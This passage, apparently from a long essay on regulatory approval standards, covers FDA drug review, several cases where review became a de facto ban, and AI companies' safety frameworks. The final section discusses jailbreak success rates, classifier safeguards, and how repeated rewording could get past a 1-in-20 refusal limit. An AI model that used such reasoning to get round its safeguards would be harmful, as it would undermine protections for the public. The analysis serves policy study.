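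The FDA also doesn't apply the 2.5% threshold mechanically. It approved eteplirsen for a fatal muscle disease in 2016 and aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in 2021, although the statistical evidence for both was disputed. The inference therefore applies to the standard for trials, not to the agency's final decisions.

### Asking patients

*Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used patients' preferences instead of disease statistics to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. In a survey, people with heart failure chose between imaginary devices with different benefits and risks. Their choices showed how much extra risk they would accept for an extra year of life.

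The researchers then imagined a device that, if it worked, would give patients one more year of life with marked limits on physical activity. Whether or not it worked, it would raise the risk of death within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and the risk of complications by 10 points. By the patients' valuations, a false approval was 3.5 times as bad as a false rejection. In a trial with 600 patients in each group, the best significance threshold was 3.2%, with 83.2% power. This is close to the usual standard.

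The best threshold depended heavily on the device's risks. It was 7.7% when the device added 5 percentage points to the risk of complications, and 1.3% when it added 12.5 points. At 15 points, patients would not want the device even if it worked.

Patients also disagreed with each other. The best threshold for a more risk-tolerant group, which tended to include people who already had a heart device, was 9.4%. More cautious patients would have wanted this device rejected without a trial. No single threshold can suit both groups. But a cautious patient can decline an approved device, while a risk-tolerant one can't get a device that the regulator has refused.

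Six device makers and the FDA paid for the study, and several of the researchers worked for these companies. The companies would gain from a more lenient threshold, but the main result barely supports one.

The FDA has begun to accommodate this kind of analysis. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian methods in drug trials. These methods start from a stated probability that a drug works and update it as results come in. The agency's medical devices division had already accepted them for years. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a first-person history by a statistician who helped develop them, credits the agency with a critical role in their spread. *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development* praises the draft's advice on choosing the starting probability and using data from earlier studies, but asks for clearer conditions on how trials should control the chance of approving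 an ineffective drug.

A Bayesian trial gives reviewers the probability that a drug works, which the cost rule needs and a conventional test doesn't provide. Reviewers still have to judge how bad each error would be. Even if the FDA used Bayesian statistics in every review, it could still apply the same approval threshold to a drug for pancreatic cancer as to one for a mild rash.

### The 1962 law

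Evidence from changes in the law depends less on assumed costs, because it shows what happened after a country made drug approval stricter or faster. Until 1962, an American company had to show only that a new drug was safe. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required proof that the drug worked.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient was new to the market) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He also built a statistical model that matched the number of new drugs well before the law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an account by critics of the agency, the model predicted about 41 a year after the law. On this estimate, the law reduced the number of new drugs by about 25 a year.

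Some of those drugs would have been useless, and keeping them off the market saved people money. Peltzman used what people paid for drugs, along with experts' ratings of the drugs, to estimate both this saving and the benefits lost on effective drugs. He found that the lost benefits greatly exceeded the saving, and that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

Critics replied that new drugs would have become rarer anyway. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious everywhere, and chemists may already have made the easier discoveries. The number of new drugs per dollar of research also fell in Britain, where no law yet required proof that drugs worked, though less steeply than in the United States. The law therefore probably explains only part of the fall.

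Critics could also object that sales are a poor guide to a drug's value, because patients and doctors often can't tell whether a drug works. After 1962 the FDA had experts re-examine drugs that were already on the market. Of about 3,400 products, it judged about 1,050 ineffective, although people had been buying them. This suggests the law prevented more waste than a measure based on sales shows. Peltzman's use of expert ratings only partly answers the objection.

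Peltzman's work showed that the harm from false rejections could be estimated. A 1977 essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes several such studies and their "exceedingly chilly reception" among policymakers. *Peltzman Revisited* later applied the idea to newer cases and found "unprecedented net benefits" from the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020. Each month's delay was exceptionally harmful during the pandemic, so this finding is weak evidence about a new drug for a common illness.

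### The drug lag

In the early 1970s William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared when the same drugs became available in Britain and the United States. Many had reached British patients years earlier, and critics began to call the delay a "drug lag". According to the Cato Institute, the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. It approved only two drugs for irregular heartbeat between 1962 and 1975. Both conditions are common and can kill, so the delays may well have caused many deaths.

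Practolol shows why a gap in approval dates is not enough to count the lives lost to delay. It was a beta-blocker, one of a class of heart drugs, and went on sale in Britain in 1970. Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. It then turned out to damage some patients' eyes, skin and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Later trials showed that other beta-blockers do save lives after a heart attack. Americans probably lost a good deal by waiting for beta-blockers, but they also avoided the injuries practolol caused.

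A fair comparison would therefore count the harmful drugs that the slower country avoided as well as the useful ones it lacked. It would also separate the regulator's delays from the manufacturer's, which is not possible from the metformin dates. The lag has largely reversed since the 1990s, and most new drugs now reach American patients first.

### Fees and deadlines

One reason for that reversal is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which set up the fees and review deadlines mentioned earlier. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and promised to meet the deadlines for nine out of ten applications. Priority drugs, those that promise a significant improvement, had the six-month limit from the start, while the limit for other drugs fell from 12 months to ten after 1997. The agency can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug as well as by approving it.

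Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated the gains and losses from the first two versions of the law. They used drug sales to value the earlier access and put the total gain at $14 billion to $31 billion, including $7 billion to $11 billion for the drug companies. They converted this total into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated that at most about 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs that later left the market for safety reasons. They called this an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

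The bound is less reliable than it sounds because Philipson and colleagues counted injuries using the FDA's file of voluntary reports from patients, doctors and companies, and most side effects are never reported there. For Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, this method gave 1,349 deaths. A team led by David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, used health insurance records instead and estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease. If 44% of those people died, Vioxx killed about 39,000 to 62,000 people. At Philipson and colleagues' figure of 16.2 life-years per death, that is a loss of about 630,000 to 1 million life-years, more than the law's entire estimated gain.

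This doesn't show that the law did more harm than good. A senior FDA official objected that the estimate of Vioxx deaths came from a model with many assumptions. More importantly, the clearest warning about Vioxx came from a trial that finished after the drug's approval in 1999. A slower review might well have approved Vioxx too, in which case the deadline did not cause most of those deaths. Still, the dispute shows that one false approval of a widely used drug can outweigh years of gains from faster reviews.

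### Approvals just before a deadline

Deadlines could also make each decision worse. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, looked for this in the timing of approvals. After the 1992 law, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month, just before the deadline, as in its fourth. There was no such peak before the law.

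They then followed 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal that other drugs had, and 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the strongest warning on an American drug label. Reviewers in a hurry may have had too little time to settle the wording of labels or plan how to manage known risks.

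These large ratios come from small numbers. In an earlier version of the study, 21 of 313 drugs had been withdrawn or received a black-box warning, and 14 of those 21 were among the 97 that the FDA had approved just before a deadline, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If those 97 drugs had been withdrawn or received the warning at the same rate as the others, there would have been about three cases instead of 14. So the study suggests about 11 extra cases, and errors in a few records could change the result noticeably.

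The FDA disputed the finding. In 2008 it released its own figures, which showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before a deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to CTV News. Janet Woodcock, who led its drug division, said that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. Carpenter's team rechecked its data and stood by its conclusion. Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Nardinelli later argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. With corrected data, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

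Part of the pattern could also arise because reviewers approve straightforward drugs early and spend all the available time on doubtful ones, which would cause more problems even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter himself said that no one could point to a single drug and show that two more months would have made a difference.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found a similar pattern without formal deadlines in drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6% of approvals, more than twice the average for the other months. Drugs approved in December, or just before month-ends and national holidays, later had more reports of hospital stays, life-threatening reactions and deaths. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and the surge was larger in years when a regulator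 had approved few drugs before December.

Cohen and colleagues think that regulators want to finish pending reviews, and that they lean towards approval because outsiders judge them by how many drugs they approve. If they are right, concern for reputation favours approval in this case.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they say the overall effect on welfare is unclear. If regulators are normally too strict, a rushed review may move them closer to the right standard, even though side effects increase. The study's data can't settle this because it covers the harm from approved drugs but not the benefits. Carpenter's study has the same limit. Even if regulators are too strict in general, it makes little sense for them to be more lenient only in December. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals over the year or taking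 a second look at drugs approved in busy periods.

### Refusals on the record

Until recently, outsiders could study the FDA's approvals much more easily than its refusals. When the agency turns down an application, it sends the company a *complete response letter* that lists the problems. The FDA used to keep these letters confidential, so the public usually heard about a refusal only if the company announced it. In 2015, FDA staff compared a sample of letters with the companies' announcements and found that the companies left out most of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness.

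In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, nearly all about products that it later approved. In September it added 89 more, including letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and it promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. Anyone can now see whether a refusal was due to a weak trial, a safety problem or a fault at a factory, which call for different remedies. Relaxing the 2.5% threshold, for example, would not help an agency that refuses many good drugs because of factory faults.

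The first batch of letters is a poor sample for measuring false rejections. The drugs in it were all eventually approved, so it shows how long refusals delayed them but not how many good drugs refusals kept off the market for good. A later approval also doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, since the company may have run the missing trial in the meantime. The letters about withdrawn applications are more useful for finding lost drugs, but someone would still have to find out whether those drugs worked.

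### Drugs that nobody developed

A strict standard can also stop a drug before any company applies for approval. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, each trial costs $100 million, and approval would bring the company $400 million. With one trial at the usual standard, the drug has a 41% chance of approval, so the company expects to make about $65 million. If the regulator requires two trials, the chance of approval falls to 32%. Even if the company runs the second trial only when the first succeeds, it expects to lose about $13 million. It therefore drops the project, although the regulator has not refused an application.

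Developing drugs became much more expensive and slower after 1962. By 1976, a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took nearly ten years instead of about two, according to the Cato Institute. The 1962 law did not cause all of the increase, because research was becoming more complicated anyway.

Companies also seem to avoid diseases for which reviews are slow. Anna Chorniy, James Bailey and two colleagues studied drugs approved between 1999 and 2005. They found that manufacturers were less likely to develop drugs for types of disease where the FDA took longer on average, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours lighter regulation. Poor understanding of a disease could explain both the slow reviews and the lack of development, since it makes drugs harder to review and to invent. Delay can also discourage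 applicants for much simpler products, as it did with new sunscreen ingredients in the United States.

Peltzman's figure of 25 missing drugs a year is still one of the few attempts to count these losses, but it can't be used to identify any of the drugs. Some would have been useless, and a company that drops a useless drug because it expects the drug to fail saves everyone time and money. To count the good drugs lost, researchers would need to know what share of the abandoned projects would have worked. The companies themselves often don't know, because they stopped before running the trial that would have shown whether the drug worked.

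## Cases where review became a ban

In a few fields, records show what safety review stopped, whereas nobody can list the drugs that companies gave up on before applying. In each of the four cases below, reviewers approved nothing for years, and someone later documented it.

### Research on in vitro fertilisation

In 1975 the US government adopted a rule on research into in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the fertilisation of a human egg outside the body. The health department could not fund such research until the Ethics Advisory Board had advised on whether it was ethically acceptable, according to the preface to the board's report. The rule did not cover what should happen if there was no board.

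The board took up the subject because Pierre Soupart, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, had applied for a grant to study fertilised eggs. In 1979 the board concluded that the government could properly fund IVF research. The department disbanded the board in 1980, before it had approved any applications, according to the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports reproductive rights. Soupart died in 1981 without having received the grant.

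For the next 13 years, the rule required approval from a board that did not exist. Any health secretary could have appointed a new one, and officials promised to in 1988, but no one did. That year, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called the result a de facto moratorium. The office could show this from the rule's text and the lack of a board, without judging any application.

Congress ended the requirement in June 1993 with a law under which the provision "shall not have any legal effect", as reproduced by CustomsMobile. Federal funding was then briefly possible, but almost none was given. In 1996 Congress itself banned federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and it has renewed that ban every year since. This suggests that many legislators had been content to get the earlier outcome without having to vote on it.

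The moratorium on federal funding for IVF research did not stop private clinics, and the first American IVF baby was born in 1981. But the National Academies reported that gaps in basic reproductive biology held clinics back, and that these gaps existed partly because ethical disputes had deprived the research of federal funds. Patients were paying for IVF while the government could not fund research to improve it.

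### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the European Community, a company that wanted to sell a genetically modified crop applied to one member state, which assessed the crop and sent its report to the others. If another state objected, the European Commission had to draft a decision and put it to a committee of national officials. If the officials did not agree, the draft went to a council of ministers. An application could stall at any of these steps without anyone voting against it.

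European approvals of genetically modified crops stopped after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would try to suspend new approvals until Europe had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in May 2003. The European Community "categorically denied" that any moratorium existed, according to the WTO (2006).

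Since nobody had adopted the moratorium in writing, the WTO panel had to infer it. Its report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), works through five questions:

1. How could officials have suspended approvals under the existing procedure?
2. Did the member states and the Commission intend to suspend them?
3. Did any application receive final approval during the period?
4. Did officials refer to a "moratorium" in documents and speeches, and how much weight did the official denial deserve against those statements?
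5. Was the history of each application consistent with a moratorium?

The last question matters most, because a run without approvals could also come from weak applications or slow applicants. The panel grouped the applications by the official step that had not happened. The complaint about two kinds of cotton, a maize and a tomato was that the Commission had never sent a draft decision to the ministers. The complaint about two kinds of oilseed rape and a fodder beet was that the Commission had never called the committee back to vote. An applicant cannot cause either delay. An annex in the WTO's *European Communities* (2017) explains that the panel built its tables of each application's history largely from chronologies the Community had supplied. The Community could therefore hardly dispute the dates.

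The panel found a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003. The complaining countries had put the start at October 1998, when approvals stopped. The panel's start date is the month of the five governments' declaration, so it did not treat the first eight months without an approval as enough to establish a moratorium.

### Why the panel judged delay and not safety

The panel treated the moratorium as a decision to delay approvals, not as a safety measure in its own right, so whether it broke trade law depended on whether it had caused "undue delay". The Community argued that waiting was reasonable while it wrote better rules and the science developed. The panel answered that a government cannot hold up applications under its current law because it would prefer a different law. It needed only one unduly delayed application to find a breach, and it relied on the one for an oilseed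 rape called MS8/RF3.

It declined to say whether the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law.

Several member states had also openly banned crops that the Community had already approved. The panel ruled against all the bans because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments, but it rejected the same argument against the moratorium. Governments that banned a crop openly therefore had to justify the ban scientifically, while those that stalled every application had to answer only for the delay. This gives officials a reason to stall applications rather than ban crops openly.

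*Panel Report on EU-Biotech* (2006), a comment by a trade scholar, criticizes the ruling on this point. It argues that a moratorium is a ban on imports whether or not anyone adopts it formally, and that an earlier panel treated a similar halt to Thai cigarette imports that way. It adds that if the approval law is a safety measure, then so is the way officials apply it. The objection is strong because a moratorium has the same effect on a farmer or exporter whether it is formal or not.

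In its interim ruling, the panel treated the moratorium as over once Europe approved a sweet maize called Bt-11 in 2004, according to IISD, a sustainable development research institute. The panel was more cautious in its final report and told Europe to correct the moratorium if it still existed, according to Our World Is Not for Sale, a campaign network. Both readings have some support. Europe has since approved dozens of modified crops for import as food and animal feed. But European farmers can still grow only one, a maize approved in 1998, and since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation openly.

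### Cannabis for research

Since 1968 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had licensed only the University of Mississippi to grow cannabis for clinical research, according to *Court Dismisses Case Demanding DEA to Move Expeditiously to License Cannabis Cultivators* (2019) by NORML, which campaigns for legalisation. In 2011 the agency refused a licence to the University of Massachusetts, although its own administrative judge had found that a second grower would be in the public interest.

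In August 2016 the DEA rejected a petition to loosen the legal controls on cannabis, as Aftergood (2016) noted in *DEA Will Not Decontrol Marijuana, and More from CRS*, but changed its policy to license more growers for research. Three years later it had neither approved nor refused any of the 26 applicants that NORML counted. A 2015 law required the government to publish a notice of certain research applications within 90 days of accepting them. No notices had appeared, according to Reason's *Federal Court Demands Answers From DEA on Stonewalled Research Cannabis Applications*.

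In June 2019 the Scottsdale Research Institute, which studies cannabis as a treatment for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, asked a federal appeals court to make the DEA act on its licence application. The court ordered the agency to respond. In August the DEA announced that it would write new regulations and said it had 33 applications pending, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. In October the agency published a corrected notice of the institute's application, and the court dismissed the case because the institute had received the notice it asked for. The institute still had no licence, and no judge had ruled on whether the three-year wait was lawful.

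The applicants also didn't know the main reason for the delay. In June 2018 Justice Department lawyers had advised that the DEA's plan would violate an international drug treaty, which requires a government agency to buy and take possession of the crop. The department kept this opinion secret until 2020 and released it after another lawsuit by the institute. The DEA issued its new rule that December. In May 2021 it told the first growers, who had applied at its invitation and waited nearly five years, that it was ready to approve them.

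This case has no equivalent of the WTO's finding. Most of the accounts come from people who wanted the licences, although the DEA's own count confirms the backlog. The harm is also uncertain. The institute complained about the quality of the Mississippi cannabis but had to use it in a trial with 76 veterans. None of the types it tested clearly outperformed a placebo, and nobody knows whether better cannabis would have.

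### Sunscreen

US law treats sunscreens as over-the-counter drugs. Companies sell nearly all of them under a *monograph*, a list of ingredients they may use without seeking approval for each product. Until 2026 the list had 16 ingredients, the last of which the FDA added in the late 1990s.

In 2002 the FDA created a way for companies to seek permission to use ingredients already sold abroad, and by 2009 they had applied for eight sunscreen ingredients. GAO's *Sunscreen* (2017), an audit that Congress required, found that the FDA took between six and 13 years to give a first answer, which in all eight cases was that it needed more data. FDA officials blamed a shortage of staff and money and a slow rule-making procedure. A review can therefore become a ban because nobody has time to carry it out, even if its standard is reasonable.

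Congress passed the Sunscreen Innovation Act in November 2014 to speed up the review of sunscreen ingredients, and the FDA met all of the law's deadlines. But all eight applications were still pending in August 2017. Companies and most of the other people GAO interviewed said the reviews were at a standstill.

The FDA wanted tests in which volunteers cover at least 75% of their skin with sunscreen, to measure how much of the ingredient enters the blood. If the level reached 0.5 nanograms per millilitre, the agency would also recommend animal studies of cancer and reproduction. It had serious reasons, because people now use far more sunscreen than in the 1970s and scientists have learned that some ingredients pass through the skin.

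The companies also had reasons to refuse. The tests would cost millions of dollars, and once an ingredient was on the list, any competitor could use it. Animal testing could also cause them trouble in Europe. None of them had firm plans to supply the data. They could have applied for approval of individual products, as the maker of ecamsule, one of the eight ingredients, had done successfully, but that process was very poorly suited to a business that often changes its formulas.

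Congress ended the standstill in 2020 by replacing the rule-making procedure with a simpler one and giving successful applicants 18 months of exclusive sales. Bemotrizinol, an ingredient long used in Europe and Asia, has gone through both systems.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2005 | A company applies to add bemotrizinol to the list |
| November 2006 | Last safety and effectiveness data arrive under this application |
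| November 2014 | FDA gives its first answer: more data needed |
| September 2024 | Another company, DSM, applies under the new system |
| December 2025 | FDA proposes to add the ingredient |
| June 2026 | FDA issues its final order |

FDA's *Final Administrative Order (OTC000039)* (2026) permits bemotrizinol at concentrations up to 6% and set 9 August 2026 as its effective date unless someone formally disputed it. DSM and its licensees have the exclusive right to sell bemotrizinol for the first 18 months. The other seven ingredients are still not on the list.

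The eventual approval doesn't prove that the FDA was wrong to ask for more data in 2014, since DSM's application included evidence of low absorption through the skin. Taking eight years to ask is much harder to defend. Older ingredients also faced a lower standard. The same order forbids combining bemotrizinol with PABA or trolamine salicylate because of safety concerns about those two, yet both remain on the list of permitted ingredients. The FDA proposed tightening the rules for existing ingredients in 2021 but has not finished doing so. It may therefore have kept out a good new ingredient while still permitting two doubtful old ones.

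### Nuclear reactors: a disputed case

Some people also count American nuclear power as a case where review became a ban. Companies need a federal licence to build a reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved no construction of new commercial plants between 1978 and 2012. President Trump's May 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC says that 133 of the reactors the government authorised from 1954 to 1978 were completed, compared with only two of those authorised since. It attributes the drop to excessive caution at the commission.

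The gap in approvals began when utilities stopped applying to build reactors. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. They cancelled many of them before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led to stricter rules.

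Critics of the NRC reply that its rules had already made reactors too expensive to order. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that new requirements in the 1970s raised the steel needed for a plant of a given size by 41% and the length of piping by 50%. Regulators also changed their rules while plants were under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work and pay interest during the delay.

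Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2020 that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the increase in nuclear plant construction costs from 1976 to 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. But some of the supervisors were there to check and document compliance, so it is hard to separate the effects of regulation from those of poor management.

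Comparisons between countries don't settle it either. Jessica Lovering and colleagues reported in 2016 that construction costs had fallen over time in South Korea, which shows that the American increase was not inevitable. But South Korea also built similar reactors one after another under a single utility, so its costs may have fallen more because of repetition than because of lighter regulation.

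When companies applied again, the NRC licensed 14 large reactors from 2012 to 2018, but companies finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. This is the best evidence that licensing was not the main obstacle. The Vogtle licence took about four years. Construction took another 11 or so and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned two licensed reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

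That evidence rules out a simple de facto ban by refusal. It does less to refute the claim that safety rules raise costs, because an approved design already includes everything the rules require. The 2025 order requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. If licensing becomes quick and companies still build few reactors, the case against the regulator will look much weaker.

### Recombinant DNA: rules that loosened

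Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, because bacteria carrying foreign genes might cause new diseases. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, the NIH issued guidelines in June 1976. They banned six types of experiment and assigned the rest to one of four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one. A national committee reviewed the riskier work.

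The restrictions on recombinant DNA research could easily have become a permanent ban. In 1977, Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the research, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of Harvard's work. But the NIH relaxed its rules as evidence came in. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. To test the danger directly, government scientists working in a high-containment laboratory inserted the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into these bacteria and gave the live bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus.

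The NIH's 1978 revision exempted about a third of experiments, and by the early 1980s most work with the laboratory strain needed only basic precautions. No known epidemic has come from such research since. This supports the decision to relax the rules, though we can't tell from it how much the remaining precautions contributed.

The NIH guidelines were easier to adjust than the IVF rule for several reasons. Low-risk experiments continued at suitable containment levels, so evidence kept accumulating, whereas the IVF rule stopped the federally funded studies that could have informed it. The NIH could also revise its guidelines without an act of Congress. Applicants had influence too, because many of the scientists who advised on the rules wanted to use the technique. This gave them a motive to relax the rules too far, and in 1978 the health secretary added more members of the public to the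 committee, partly to address that concern.

In 1983 the NIH approved a new kind of experiment, an outdoor test of modified bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. Opponents sued, a judge halted the test, and it did not take place until 1987.

### What the cases share

In the four main cases, delay stopped far more than refusal did. No IVF application reached a decision, the cannabis growers received neither approval nor refusal, and the sunscreen companies got requests for more data. While an application is pending, officials have little to defend because the applicant has no refusal to appeal. The exceptions were cases where someone else, such as the WTO panel, had the power to demand an answer.

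Ending the stoppage took an act of Congress for IVF and sunscreen, a trade dispute and new labelling laws for the crops, and lawsuits and a new regulation for cannabis. Reviewers did not end any of the four simply by reconsidering their own standard. Most applicants have no allies who can bring about changes like these. People also had a partial way around each stoppage, such as private IVF clinics or cannabis grown in Mississippi, which probably made it easier to tolerate.

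We chose these cases because review became a ban, so the patterns they share may not be causes. Suppose 18 of 20 de facto bans had no enforceable deadline for a decision, but neither did 900 of 1,000 gates of all kinds. Missing deadlines would then be equally common in both groups, which would give us no evidence that they lead to bans. Including recombinant DNA doesn't solve the problem, because we chose that case for its outcome too, in that its rules loosened.

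This selection of cases also favours bans that someone powerful disliked. A ban on research by a few unknown scientists may leave no lawsuit or audit, and people may never call a review a ban if it kept out dangerous products. Someone who collected disasters instead, starting with the death of Ellen Roche, would find just as many careless approvals and might conclude that reviews are too weak. To learn how often review becomes a ban, researchers would have to list every review process created in some period and follow all of them, including those that work.

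## AI companies' own release reviews

AI companies' release reviews are recent enough that researchers can follow them from the start, including the ones that didn't stop a release. Most people call the policies for these reviews safety frameworks, though companies use their own names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published the first of the twelve policies that METR compared, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies.

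### How a safety framework works

A safety framework sets a *capability threshold* for each ability that would make a model dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

xAI (2025), the maker of the Grok models, lists its tests as questions on practical virology, laboratory protocols in which the model must find a planted mistake, and hacking exercises. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a real attacker succeed, so reviewers have to judge this from the scores.

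Some of the safeguards required for a model above the threshold are meant to prevent misuse. For example, *classifiers* are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Other safeguards protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without classifiers.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the people who first decide on a release also run the business. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being risky too. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025),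 OpenAI's leaders get advice from a staff group but may act without it, a board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them.

### Limits with numbers

Most thresholds are stated in words, such as "meaningful uplift" to someone making a weapon, but a few companies have used numbers. In the table, xAI's limits are conditions for releasing a model, while a model that reaches OpenAI's or Anthropic's level requires stronger precautions.

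| Company | What it measures | Level |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2025 | Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | Fewer than 1 in 20 |
| xAI, 2025 | Lies on MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to lie | Fewer than 1 in 2 |
| OpenAI | Speed of AI progress | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Speed of AI progress | Twice the rate expected without much help from AI |

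By the 3/n rule, a model that refused 60 restricted questions in a row would probably meet xAI's first limit, which is 1 in 20. But the limit would do little to stop a persistent user. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. Under the cost rule, a limit of 1 in 20 suits a failure that is 19 times as bad as a success is good. That ratio could be reasonable for a single answer, since most answers would not bring anyone close to a weapon, but xAI did not explain how it chose the limit.

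AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, complained in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI had not specified whether the 1 in 20 limit applied when users tried *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. xAI had also not said whether it met the limit. When xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, it dismissed concerns about the model's MASK results because it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant, though the framework made no exception for such models.

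Results also depend heavily on the test. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model complied with at most 2% of harmful chat requests, even when users tried jailbreaks, but it complied with 30% of requests on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks as an agent. The AgentHarm result did not break the 1 in 20 limit because that limit applied only to xAI's own set of biology and chemistry questions.

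xAI kept both limits when it revised its framework in December 2025. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June has neither. xAI now promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, which sounds firmer but gives outsiders nothing to check.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team works at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a lot by adopting what other companies already do.

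The frameworks scored highest on describing how the company decides whether to go ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They scored much lower on clear commitments to stop development if safeguards fell short. Eight scored 25% or less, and none scored more than 50%. No company had explained why its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a level it had set in advance.

The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, and the grading involves judgement. Stelling and colleagues gave every company 10% or less for measurable limits on safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's limit of 1 in 20. SaferAI also helped write the framework from the Emirati company G42, which came third. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades a wider range of safety practices. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again came first, while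 xAI fell from fourth to seventh place with a failing grade.

### Safeguards added in doubt

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out through testing that the model had reached the threshold for helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Without waiting to settle the question, the company released the model with the safeguards its policy required above that threshold, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included classifiers for weapons-related content and stronger protection for the model's weights.

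The classifiers imposed a small burden compared with holding back the model. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested an early version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The share of successful jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. Running the model took about 24% more computing power.

Anthropic could act on an unclear result because the safeguards imposed little burden. Suppose that releasing a model past the threshold without extra safeguards would do 1,000 units of harm, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. If they impose a burden of 10 units, the company should add them once the chance that the model is past the threshold exceeds 1%. If the only way to prevent the harm were a pause with a burden of 500 units, the chance would have to exceed 50%. An unclear test result can therefore justify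 adding classifiers but will often not justify a pause.

Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use these tests to argue that the risk is low, though passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

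### Version 3.0 drops the pause

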